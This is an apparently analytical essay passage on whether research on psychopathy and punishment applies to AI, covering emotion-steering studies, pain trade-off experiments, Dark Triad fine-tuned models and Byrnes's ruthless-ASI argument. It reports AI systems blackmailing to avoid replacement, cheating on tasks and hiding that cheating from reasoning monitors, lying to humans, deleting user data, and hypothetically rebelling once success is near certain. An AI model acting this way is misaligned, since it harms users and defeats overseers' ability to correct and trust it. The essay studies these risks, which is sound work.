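The desperate runs are closer to the angry, reactive aggression of offenders who have antisocial personality disorder without psychopathy than to the classic picture of psychopathy, in which a person does harm because he feels too little. Intense emotion can undermine restraint in people too.

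Another result fits Lykken's low-fear hypothesis better. Subtracting the "nervous" representation increased blackmail, and the model wrote confident justifications with few moral reservations. If nervousness normally makes the assistant hesitate, removing it should have this effect. But the model may also have been writing as a confident schemer, a character we would expect to blackmail people.

Emotion-like states are evidently not enough for restraint, and pleasant ones are not always safer. Adding "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. "Calm" reduced both blackmail and cheating, but it also made the model more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The object of the emotion probably matters too. Steering added desperation in general, and the scenario directed it at Alex's own replacement, which Alex could try to prevent through blackmail. The same desperation about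 harm to Kyle might have had the opposite effect.

### Function and feeling

Sofroniew and colleagues say that Sonnet 4.5 has "functional emotions". They mean that it behaves somewhat like a person who has an emotion, and that internal representations of the emotion help cause the behavior. They do not claim that the model feels anything, and their experiments could not show whether it does.

The researchers also describe important differences from human emotion. The model uses the same directions to represent emotions in the assistant, the user and characters in stories. These directions mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. They looked for a lasting emotional state and found no convincing one, although the model can look back at earlier text and reactivate the same emotion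 representation when it becomes relevant.

This could matter for restraint, because fear of a penalty has to be active at the moment of temptation. A model that represents danger while reading a warning might no longer represent it 50 steps later, when it finds a way to cheat. That would resemble the attention problem Newman proposed in psychopathy, but the study did not test for it.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), two psychologists who study emotion, argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that even the word "functional" is too strong. They say emotions have two main functions, which are to help a person interpret a situation and to reorganize how the person deals with it. When a person is frightened, for example, their attention narrows, they make decisions faster and their body prepares to act, and these changes last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Sonnet 4.5 partly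 does the first, but they see no evidence of the second, because the network processes every word through the same fixed sequence of steps and an emotion direction affects the output just as any other information would.

Goldenberg and Gross also object that the model has one consistent pattern for each emotion, whereas brain activity during fear varies between people and occasions. This objection is weaker than their first, because they also say that an emotion need not take any particular physical form. If so, a machine's fear need not vary as brain activity does.

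The objection about reorganization is a good reason not to equate these states with human emotions. But an affect-like mechanism only has to mark outcomes as good or bad and influence a wide range of choices. The directions in Sonnet 4.5 come close to that, since they affected its preferences, blackmail, cheating and sycophancy. The main doubt is how much they influence the model without steering.

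If language models have emotion-like mechanisms, the experiments on penalties in training are weaker evidence against step 5, the claim that consequences cannot restrain a capable AI that lacks them. The models that learned to decline difficult puzzles had no built-in fear, but they had learned from human text and may already have had emotion-like representations. Nobody has shown whether those representations helped the models learn restraint.

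### Adding pain

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, used a similar method to find a direction for pain in 25 open-weight models. They compared sentences about physical injury, grief, humiliation and other kinds of pain with sentences about fear, anger and neutral subjects. The direction appeared even in small models and in models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants.

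The researchers trained versions of Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, not to reply that an AI feels no pain, then steered each version while it chose between two buttons. The table gives the percentage of choices in which the mid-sized version picked the harmful button. Steering in a random direction shows the effect of interference in general.

| Harmful choice and alternative | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
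|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete its own parameters, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |

The pain direction left the model's factual knowledge intact. On 100 factual questions, 138 of the model's 200 answers were correct with the direction and 137 without it. This looks like the case of Elliot, who kept his intelligence but made ruinous choices. The model was as likely to destroy itself as to hurt the user.

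A further test casts doubt on that comparison. When the researchers asked which button was better to press and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts. Steering may have made the model favor whichever option described something painful, regardless of the consequences. Steering with the pain direction also reduced how often the model pressed a harmless button that promised relief, from 86% to 56%, so an attempt to escape pain does not explain its choices either.

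Steering with the fear direction had no more effect than steering with a random one. But the unsteered model hardly ever chose harm, so it had almost no room to improve, and the result does not show that fear fails to restrain models.

In the same study, insulting or dismissing a model activated its pain direction without steering. But across 140 such conversations, the model had 560 opportunities to choose the harmful button and never did. Steering results can therefore mislead, because a direction that can cause harm when researchers amplify it may have little effect at ordinary levels, at least when the harm is this extreme.

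### Giving up points to avoid pain

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) tested whether models would give up points to avoid pain that exists only in a description. They told nine models to score as many points as possible by picking 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth its own value in points. They also told the models that picking 3 would bring "a momentary feeling of pain", which they rated from 1 to 10. They ran the game 50 times at each level. Without the threat of pain, every model always picked 3.

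Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly picked 3 when the pain was mild and switched to a lower number once the pain passed a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was. Command R+ behaved inconsistently when the researchers described the pain in words instead of numbers. It gave up points to avoid intense pain but went back to collecting them when the pain was "excruciating".

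The size of the penalty made no detectable difference to Gemini and PaLM 2, or to the men with psychopathy in Blair's 2004 experiment. But the men responded too often, while the two models held back every time. A system can therefore be insensitive to the size of a penalty without being insensitive to punishment.

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, repeated the game with Gemma 2, a small Google model, and examined its internal activity. Gemma avoided the pain almost every time. Its activity distinguished pain from pleasure and contained information about the intensity, so it seems to have represented how bad the pain would be without this affecting its choice. Steering along the direction from pain to pleasure shifted the model's preference between 2 and 3. However, the researchers could recover much of the difference between pain and pleasure from the prompt's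 words alone, so some of the signal may reflect vocabulary.

Pain may also be the wrong threat to use when testing a machine. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) instead used outcomes that could happen to an AI system: less computing power, restricted abilities, human oversight, shutdown and deletion, as well as an offer of free time. Of 48 combinations of model and outcome, only 5 showed a coherent trade-off and 26 showed none. Those 26 may not all be cases of indifference, because a model that always avoids deletion also makes no trade-off. But the results give little reason to think that models have a general aversion to harm to themselves that they weigh consistently against other goals.

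Keeling and colleagues conclude that some models may represent how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people, but they do not treat their game as a test of whether models can feel. A model could learn from ordinary text that people give up small gains to avoid severe pain, and answer as a person would. The game also involves no learning from punishment, because the promised pain never arrives and each run starts over.

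### Psychopathic traits in models

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern California made a more direct comparison with psychopathy in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They trained models to have psychopathic, narcissistic or Machiavellian (strategically manipulative) personalities, which psychologists together call the Dark Triad. They used personality questionnaires with the most extreme answers filled in, and as few as 36 questions were enough to change a model.

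The researchers then gave the models different questionnaires and some short scenarios. Models with psychopathic training averaged 3.58 out of 5 for psychopathy, compared with 2.16 for the original models. They endorsed harm in 50% of dilemmas where the benefits did not justify it, up from 22%, and lied for gain about 1.5 times in three opportunities, up from 1.0. But the training was not very specific to psychopathy, since these models scored even higher for Machiavellianism (3.96).

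None of this measures punishment insensitivity. A model that has learned to agree strongly with callous statements will probably agree with other callous statements and pick the callous option in a story. A person's high score on Hare's checklist is based on an interview and a record of past behavior, whereas these models had only learned to answer questions in a certain way.

The researchers had also given 277 people tasks in which choices bring gains and losses. In one, each pump of a balloon earns money, but the money is lost if the balloon bursts. They did not give these tasks to the models because the tasks depend on feedback from trial to trial, but testing whether a model learns from punishment requires such feedback. Even among the people, performance on the tasks did not help predict psychopathy scores, while low empathy did. A psychopathic model might therefore learn to avoid losses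 as quickly as any other.

*Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, an article by Crable from the same university, goes much further, claiming that AI is sociopathic by nature because it feels nothing, and that human sociopaths at least fear repercussions for themselves. Whether AI feels anything is an open question, and the claim about human sociopaths is nearly the reverse of Lykken's low-fear hypothesis.

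Crable also describes a remedy from Antonio Damasio, who would give AI systems internal variables that represent their own "health" and a drive to keep those variables in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. Alex's blackmail illustrates the risk of giving a system only a drive to protect itself, because it then has a reason to threaten anyone who endangers it. Damasio also wants the system to treat harm to others as if it were happening to itself, so that harming someone would upset its balance too.

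## Whether the findings carry over to AI

Damasio's remedy depends on the assumption that machines need something like the emotions that restrain people. The move from step 4 to step 5 in the argument about AI depends on the same assumption. If reasoning alone does not restrain a person, restraint must also depend on something else. But that something need not be emotion, and a machine might not need it even if people do.

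*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) argues that an AI system can only imitate empathy, as a psychopath does, and that without real empathy it lacks something indispensable to lasting ethics. One of its examples is an AI system that asked a person online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps bots out of websites, and denied being a robot. But empathetic people tell such lies too, so the example doesn't show that a lack of empathy caused this one.

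### Failing to learn from a penalty, or not minding it

A more careful argument from 2022 starts with two experiments on men with psychopathy. In Blair's 2004 task, losing points did little to stop them from responding. In Drayton's, they ignored what a cartoon figure could see unless they needed that information. The argument's conclusion is that engineers should never build AI agents that cannot learn from punishment, or that can choose when to take other minds into account.

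People are most consistently violent between the ages of two and three. Most stop hitting because other children refuse to play with them when they hit, and a child who learned nothing from these small punishments might never stop. Laws also rely on punishment, since the state jails robbers but doesn't reward everyone else for not robbing.

Most AI training uses a single score for good and bad results. According to the 2022 argument, more general agents that keep learning may develop separate systems for seeking good outcomes and avoiding bad ones, as brains seem to have. Engineers might then neglect the avoidance system, because punishing a machine seems cruel or because it is easier to specify what an agent should do than everything it shouldn't.

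The advice about punishment is easy to follow for current systems, since almost any agent trained on a single score learns from penalties. The worry about separate systems is reasonable but speculative, and the experiments give the argument less support than it needs. Several studies found no learning deficit in psychopathy, and psychologists disagree about what Drayton's task measures.

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety at the organization Astera, objected to calling psychopathy a deficit. He wrote that if most people like scary films and he doesn't, his brain isn't necessarily broken and may just have an unusual setting. Similarly, a person with psychopathy may find only slightly unpleasant what most people find very unpleasant. The men in Blair's experiment may have pressed the button partly for fun, and Byrnes suspected that they would beat more cautious people at a game that rewarded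 boldness. Shiv's coin toss was such a game, although the people who did well at it had brain damage, not psychopathy.

In terms of the learning equation, Byrnes was describing a learner who is indifferent rather than slow. A toddler who doesn't mind playing alone will keep hitting even if he learns normally. Byrnes's description fits the callous boys in Hawes and Dadds's study, who improved when their parents used rewards but gained little from time-out. It fits the English prisoners less well, because they also seemed to make more mistakes when both objects won points.

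If psychopathy is a failure to learn from penalties, a machine that learns normally from them doesn't have the problem. But if psychopathy is instead an unusual pattern in what a person finds unpleasant, a machine could learn perfectly from every penalty and still resemble a psychopath, because its engineers hadn't made other people's suffering one of the penalties.

Byrnes also doubted that punishment is what makes people care about each other. He did not think that being scolded for breaking a rule was the reason he wanted his children to be free from suffering. He cited twin and adoption studies, which find that the home people grow up in has barely noticeable effects on how they behave as adults. He thought a person with psychopathy would still have it if they had grown up with nothing but rewards.

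### Ruthless by default

Byrnes has since made a broader argument that does not depend on experiments with prisoners. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he predicts that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, will lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals, unless researchers invent a way to prevent it. He expects this to lead to human extinction.

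Byrnes starts from the fact that an AI system that could run companies for years or found new sciences would not be choosing its actions at random. He thinks there are only two realistic explanations for how it would find the rare actions that work.

If an AI system has preferences about the future and searches for actions that will satisfy them, it will use any available means that nothing rules out. If its goal is for people to be happy, drugging them by force may be the most reliable method. If it is meant to treat lying as bad, it will treat getting caught lying as bad instead. According to Byrnes, researchers who built such systems before language models became dominant know this from experience.

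The other explanation is imitation. A system can achieve impressive things by predicting what a skilled person would do and doing it. Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their abilities this way. Most people aren't ruthless, so he doesn't expect today's models to be ruthless by default.

People also plan and seek outcomes, so his argument needs to explain why they are different. He attributes the difference to social drives that evolution gave them. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) focuses on one he calls Approval Reward. It makes people feel good when someone they like is pleased with them, and also when they are alone and imagine that approval. A related drive, Sympathy Reward, makes a friend's pleasure feel good and a friend's pain feel bad. He thinks both drives are weak in sociopaths.

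Byrnes argues that rewarding good conduct from outside would not have the same effect. If an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following a rule, the robot will come to want her to notice it following rules. Approval Reward is different because the brain's reward system responds to a person's own thoughts, including a mean plan hidden from friends.

Byrnes's conclusion is almost the opposite of step 5. The ruthless AI he describes responds extremely well to consequences. A penalty restrains it as long as it expects to be caught, as with the rule-breaking agent whose behavior depended on its chance of detection, but the AI has no other reason to hold back. Studies of punishment insensitivity therefore lend his argument little support.

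### Objections to Byrnes

In the replies, a reader pointed out that people pursue goals well enough to build a civilization without being ruthless. Byrnes agrees that this makes a solution likely, and he is trying to find one. But he doesn't treat it as proof, because a decent human character might depend on growing up with a human body among other people. The human example also doesn't guarantee that companies would use a solution if they had one.

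Another reader was more hopeful about character training, which teaches a language model to act as a decent and principled assistant. This reader thought it more than 50% likely that such a character would survive further training. People interpret new experiences through the values they already have, and a model might do the same. Engineers could also keep repeating the character training so it never became a negligible part of what the model learns.

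Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years and invent whole new sciences, as people have since 30,000 BC. He thinks today's models could not do this, and that models that could would have to keep changing their own parameters. They would also need a way to select which new ideas to keep. He thinks that selection would have to depend on what achieves results, so over the centuries the pursuit of results would dilute whatever the models had learned from people.

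Part of this reply is Byrnes's February 2026 forecast of what language models will be able to do, which progress could quickly make outdated. If a model taught itself for a long time, his concern about dilution would still apply, but so would the reader's proposal to keep reinforcing the model's character. In his 2025 essay, Byrnes said he did not know who was right about whether language models' good behavior would last as they became more powerful.

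Other readers doubted that there are only two routes to great ability. One suggested letting a model think at length and then training it on its best work, or building language models into conventional software. Byrnes expects mistakes to accumulate with the first approach. He doubts the second would work because a model probably couldn't master an entire new field just by reading notes about it. He adds that he would probably have heard of another promising route if one existed, but this is a weak argument because the field changes so fast.

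The same reader wrote that pretending to care about friends while exploiting them would fail badly in the long run. People are good at reading each other, and keeping two stories straight takes effort. This pressure may be why people evolved to care sincerely. Engineers could apply more of it to AI, because they can examine a model's internal activity and rerun a situation with changes.

Byrnes thinks it is easy to keep two stories straight, as people do when they discuss a television drama and then its actors. He thinks lying is tiring mainly because most people feel bad about it. He expects a capable AI to recognize when engineers are testing it, and he thinks training against signs of scheming may teach it to hide its thoughts. The behavior of Baker's coding model is evidence for the last point, since it kept cheating after training had removed signs of cheating from its written reasoning.

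The evidence on psychopathy is hard to apply to this dispute. Psychopathy is rare, as one would expect if exploiting people usually fails, but it has not disappeared. Researchers also recruit most of their participants in prisons, so they know much less about people who exploit others and never get caught.

### The successful psychopath

Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, examines the comparison as a question for law and philosophy and describes both AI agents and psychopaths as "amoral yet rational". Both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion but are good at finding ways to achieve their goals. An AI system lacks these emotions because, as far as anyone can show, it isn't sentient, whereas people with psychopathy are sentient but have an emotional impairment. People also choose and reconsider their own goals, while an AI agent pursues goals that someone has given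 it.

Nerantzi has in mind the psychopaths whom researchers call subclinical or successful. They score very high on Factor 1 but have only mildly raised scores on Factor 2. They are callous and manipulative, but they plan well, control their impulses and may have good jobs in finance. She compares them to *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational and selfish person of economic theory.

Most research on punishment has tested prisoners, whose high total psychopathy scores usually mean they are impulsive as well as callous. The results may not apply to successful psychopaths, who may still react physically to stress. The unconvicted psychopaths in Ishikawa's study had stronger heart-rate responses to stress than other men did.

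The idea of AI as a rational planner also conflicts with the idea that it would be insensitive to punishment. *Homo economicus* should be easy to deter, because he compares the penalty with the gain and obeys whenever the penalty is larger. Nerantzi herself suggests that economic motives might make punishment work on agents that cannot suffer. The argument about AI combines the rational planning attributed to psychopaths in business with the punishment insensitivity found in psychopaths in prison, and researchers have not clearly shown that the two traits occur together.

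A defender of the argument could reply that both groups are callous, and that callousness is what matters. Factor 1 was the half of the checklist that predicted weak reactions to threat, and it also predicted the English prisoners' errors when they chose between losses. These findings give the reply some support, but Factor 1 was only weakly related to reactions to threat, the result on errors came from 40 men, and neither study tested successful psychopaths.

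Nerantzi is also more confident about the emotional deficit than the evidence allows. She relies partly on Blair's finding that offenders with psychopathy do not distinguish moral rules from conventions, which later research failed to confirm. Her main conclusion is about consistency, so it does not depend on that finding. Either courts should reconsider punishing people who lack moral emotions, or lacking them is not enough to exempt AI from criminal responsibility.

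### Giving machines something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose machines with a stake in their own survival. They observe that engineers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. Living things have a goal of their own, homeostasis, which means keeping their bodies within the limits that sustain life. In creatures with minds, feelings express how well this is going. Man and Damasio suggest that a machine that had to regulate itself in a similar way might acquire motives and a new way to judge its own behavior. They say it would have "equivalents to feeling" and work better in varied environments.

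Man and Damasio's proposal was about making machines care what they do, not specifically about restraint. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, applied it to empathy in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). They argue that existing work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognize emotions and act sympathetically but leaves out affect, and so promotes "sociopathic behaviors". They conclude that AI must be artificially vulnerable and fully empathic to be safe for people.

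Jonas Kaplan, another member of the group, told Crable that a model flexible enough to do good things its makers did not anticipate will also be able to do bad ones, which is a practical reason for wanting something more general than rules. Crable adds that threatening an AI system with shutdown might only encourage it to evade detection. An agent that cared about the harm would have a reason to avoid it even where no rule covered it and nobody was watching.

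In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested part of the idea in simulations. Each simulated agent learned to keep its own internal state in balance. In one version, agents could observe a partner's state. In another, the partner's distress also disturbed their own. Across three simple environments, agents helped each other only in the second version. In further tests, agents learned to infer a partner's state from its outward signs of emotion, which relied on the assumption that agent and partner were built somewhat alike.

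These agents resemble the usual description of psychopathy because knowing about someone's distress did not make them help. But the design nearly guarantees the result. Suppose helping lowers an agent's well-being by 1 point and raises its partner's by 3. An agent that cares only about itself loses by helping, but if half of the partner's gain passes to the agent, it ends up half a point ahead. An engineer could get the same result without any body or homeostasis by adding half of the partner's well-being to the agent's reward. The simulations support the view that an agent needs some stake in others' welfare, but not that the stake has to take the form of vulnerability.

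Empathy can also go wrong. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes warns that an extremely capable AI with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips, because it would want people to feel pleasure by any means. It might also care about the wrong things, such as teddy bears, or not care about people, much as most people don't care about bacteria. Byrnes would add Approval Reward so that the AI took pride in being honest and respecting what people want, but he does not yet know how to build it.

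An AI might also remove any moral sense its makers had built in. *Against Coercion* (2026) raises the question of why an AI that could rewrite itself would not take a digital "Psychopathy Pill", deleting its moral sense to become more efficient. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop loving their children, because they love them now. Byrnes argues more generally that an agent that wants something to happen has a reason to keep wanting it. This gives an agent a reason to keep its moral sense only if it values that moral sense. An agent that experienced its moral sense as an obstacle to its real goals would have a reason to delete it.

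### What a machine could use instead

Even if people need affect to restrain themselves, something else might restrain a machine. The puzzle-solving models learned to hold back without built-in fear, and constrained learning can also limit harm without it. People with weak empathy may have substitutes for it too. Nerantzi reports Maibom's argument that there are other routes to a deep understanding of morality.

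The best reply is that the machine substitutes are narrow, because each covers only the mistakes or harms that engineers thought to measure. Human emotions can react to a cruelty that nobody has thought to prohibit. This is a good reason to want a mechanism that works across many situations, but it doesn't show that the mechanism has to resemble an emotion.

Risk aversion is a more general substitute for fear. A reader of Byrnes's *Notes* defended it, citing a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. The idea is to train an AI system to value each additional gain much less than the last, so that it prefers a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing power. Suppose the value it places on x dollars is

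u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/100)

A guaranteed $500 is then worth 0.993, and no amount of money is worth more than 1. If a failed rebellion leaves the system with nothing, even a rebellion that could win it the whole world is worth less than the $500 unless the chance of success is above 99.3%. Raising the payment to $1,000 raises that threshold to about 99.995%. These preferences can deter the system from rebelling even if it has no dread of failure.

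In his reply to the reader, Byrnes doubts that paying an AI would produce honest help with problems where people can't check the answers, because the AI can earn the money with advice that only sounds good. The essay had already raised a more basic problem, that risk aversion is "a very different thing from niceness". A ruthless AI that is afraid of getting caught will wait until it has an excellent plan. In the essay's example, the AI would rebel if it became capable enough to be 99.999% sure of success.

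People, too, can hold back from doing wrong because they fear punishment or because they don't want to hurt others. A man who leaves a coat on the rack only because he fears the police has no reason to leave it there when they are away, but he still has one if he doesn't want to hurt the owner. Experiments that use shocks and lost points study fear of punishment, because a wrong choice harms nobody else. Most of the worry about AI concerns the other motive, not wanting to hurt others. S.M. had almost no fear but did not prey on other people, so at least one person has kept her concern for others without much fear for herself.

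Fear may still be more useful than this suggests, because people do not calculate it afresh each time. Someone who learned as a child to dread being caught may feel uneasy about stealing even when nobody could know. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. He worries that an AI with the same motive would stop being honest once it was powerful enough to be certain that nobody could catch it. But he notices that the thought of being caught bothers him even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and concludes that what really matters to him is being an honest person. He thinks that kind of motive could survive in an AI much more powerful than people, but only if engineers set it up in the right way.

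The human evidence is also limited because psychopathy changes several things at once. A prisoner with a high total psychopathy score may have weak reactions to threat, narrow attention, poor impulse control and an unusual response to rewards, as well as years of drug use. His failure to hold back does not show which of the affected capacities a machine could lack and still restrain itself. Defenders of step 5 can point to Elliot as a clearer case, because he changed after an operation, but the brain damage may also have left him unable to abandon a choice that was no longer rewarded.

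Both conditions also occur in brains that evolved to use emotion. Removing a part from a system shows what that system needs, not what a different system would need. When a car's power steering pump fails, the car becomes harder to steer than one built without power steering. Similarly, a person with weak emotions may have trouble because the rest of his brain relies on signals that don't arrive, while a machine designed without such signals could rely on something else.

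This objection is strong when the findings are applied to a trading system or a chess program, but weaker for the AI that Byrnes studies, which would learn in much the way a brain does. It may also be weaker for language models, if their decisions depend on the emotion-like representations that Anthropic found. Researchers could test this by weakening these representations during training and checking whether the model still learned to avoid penalties and whether it became more willing to harm others.
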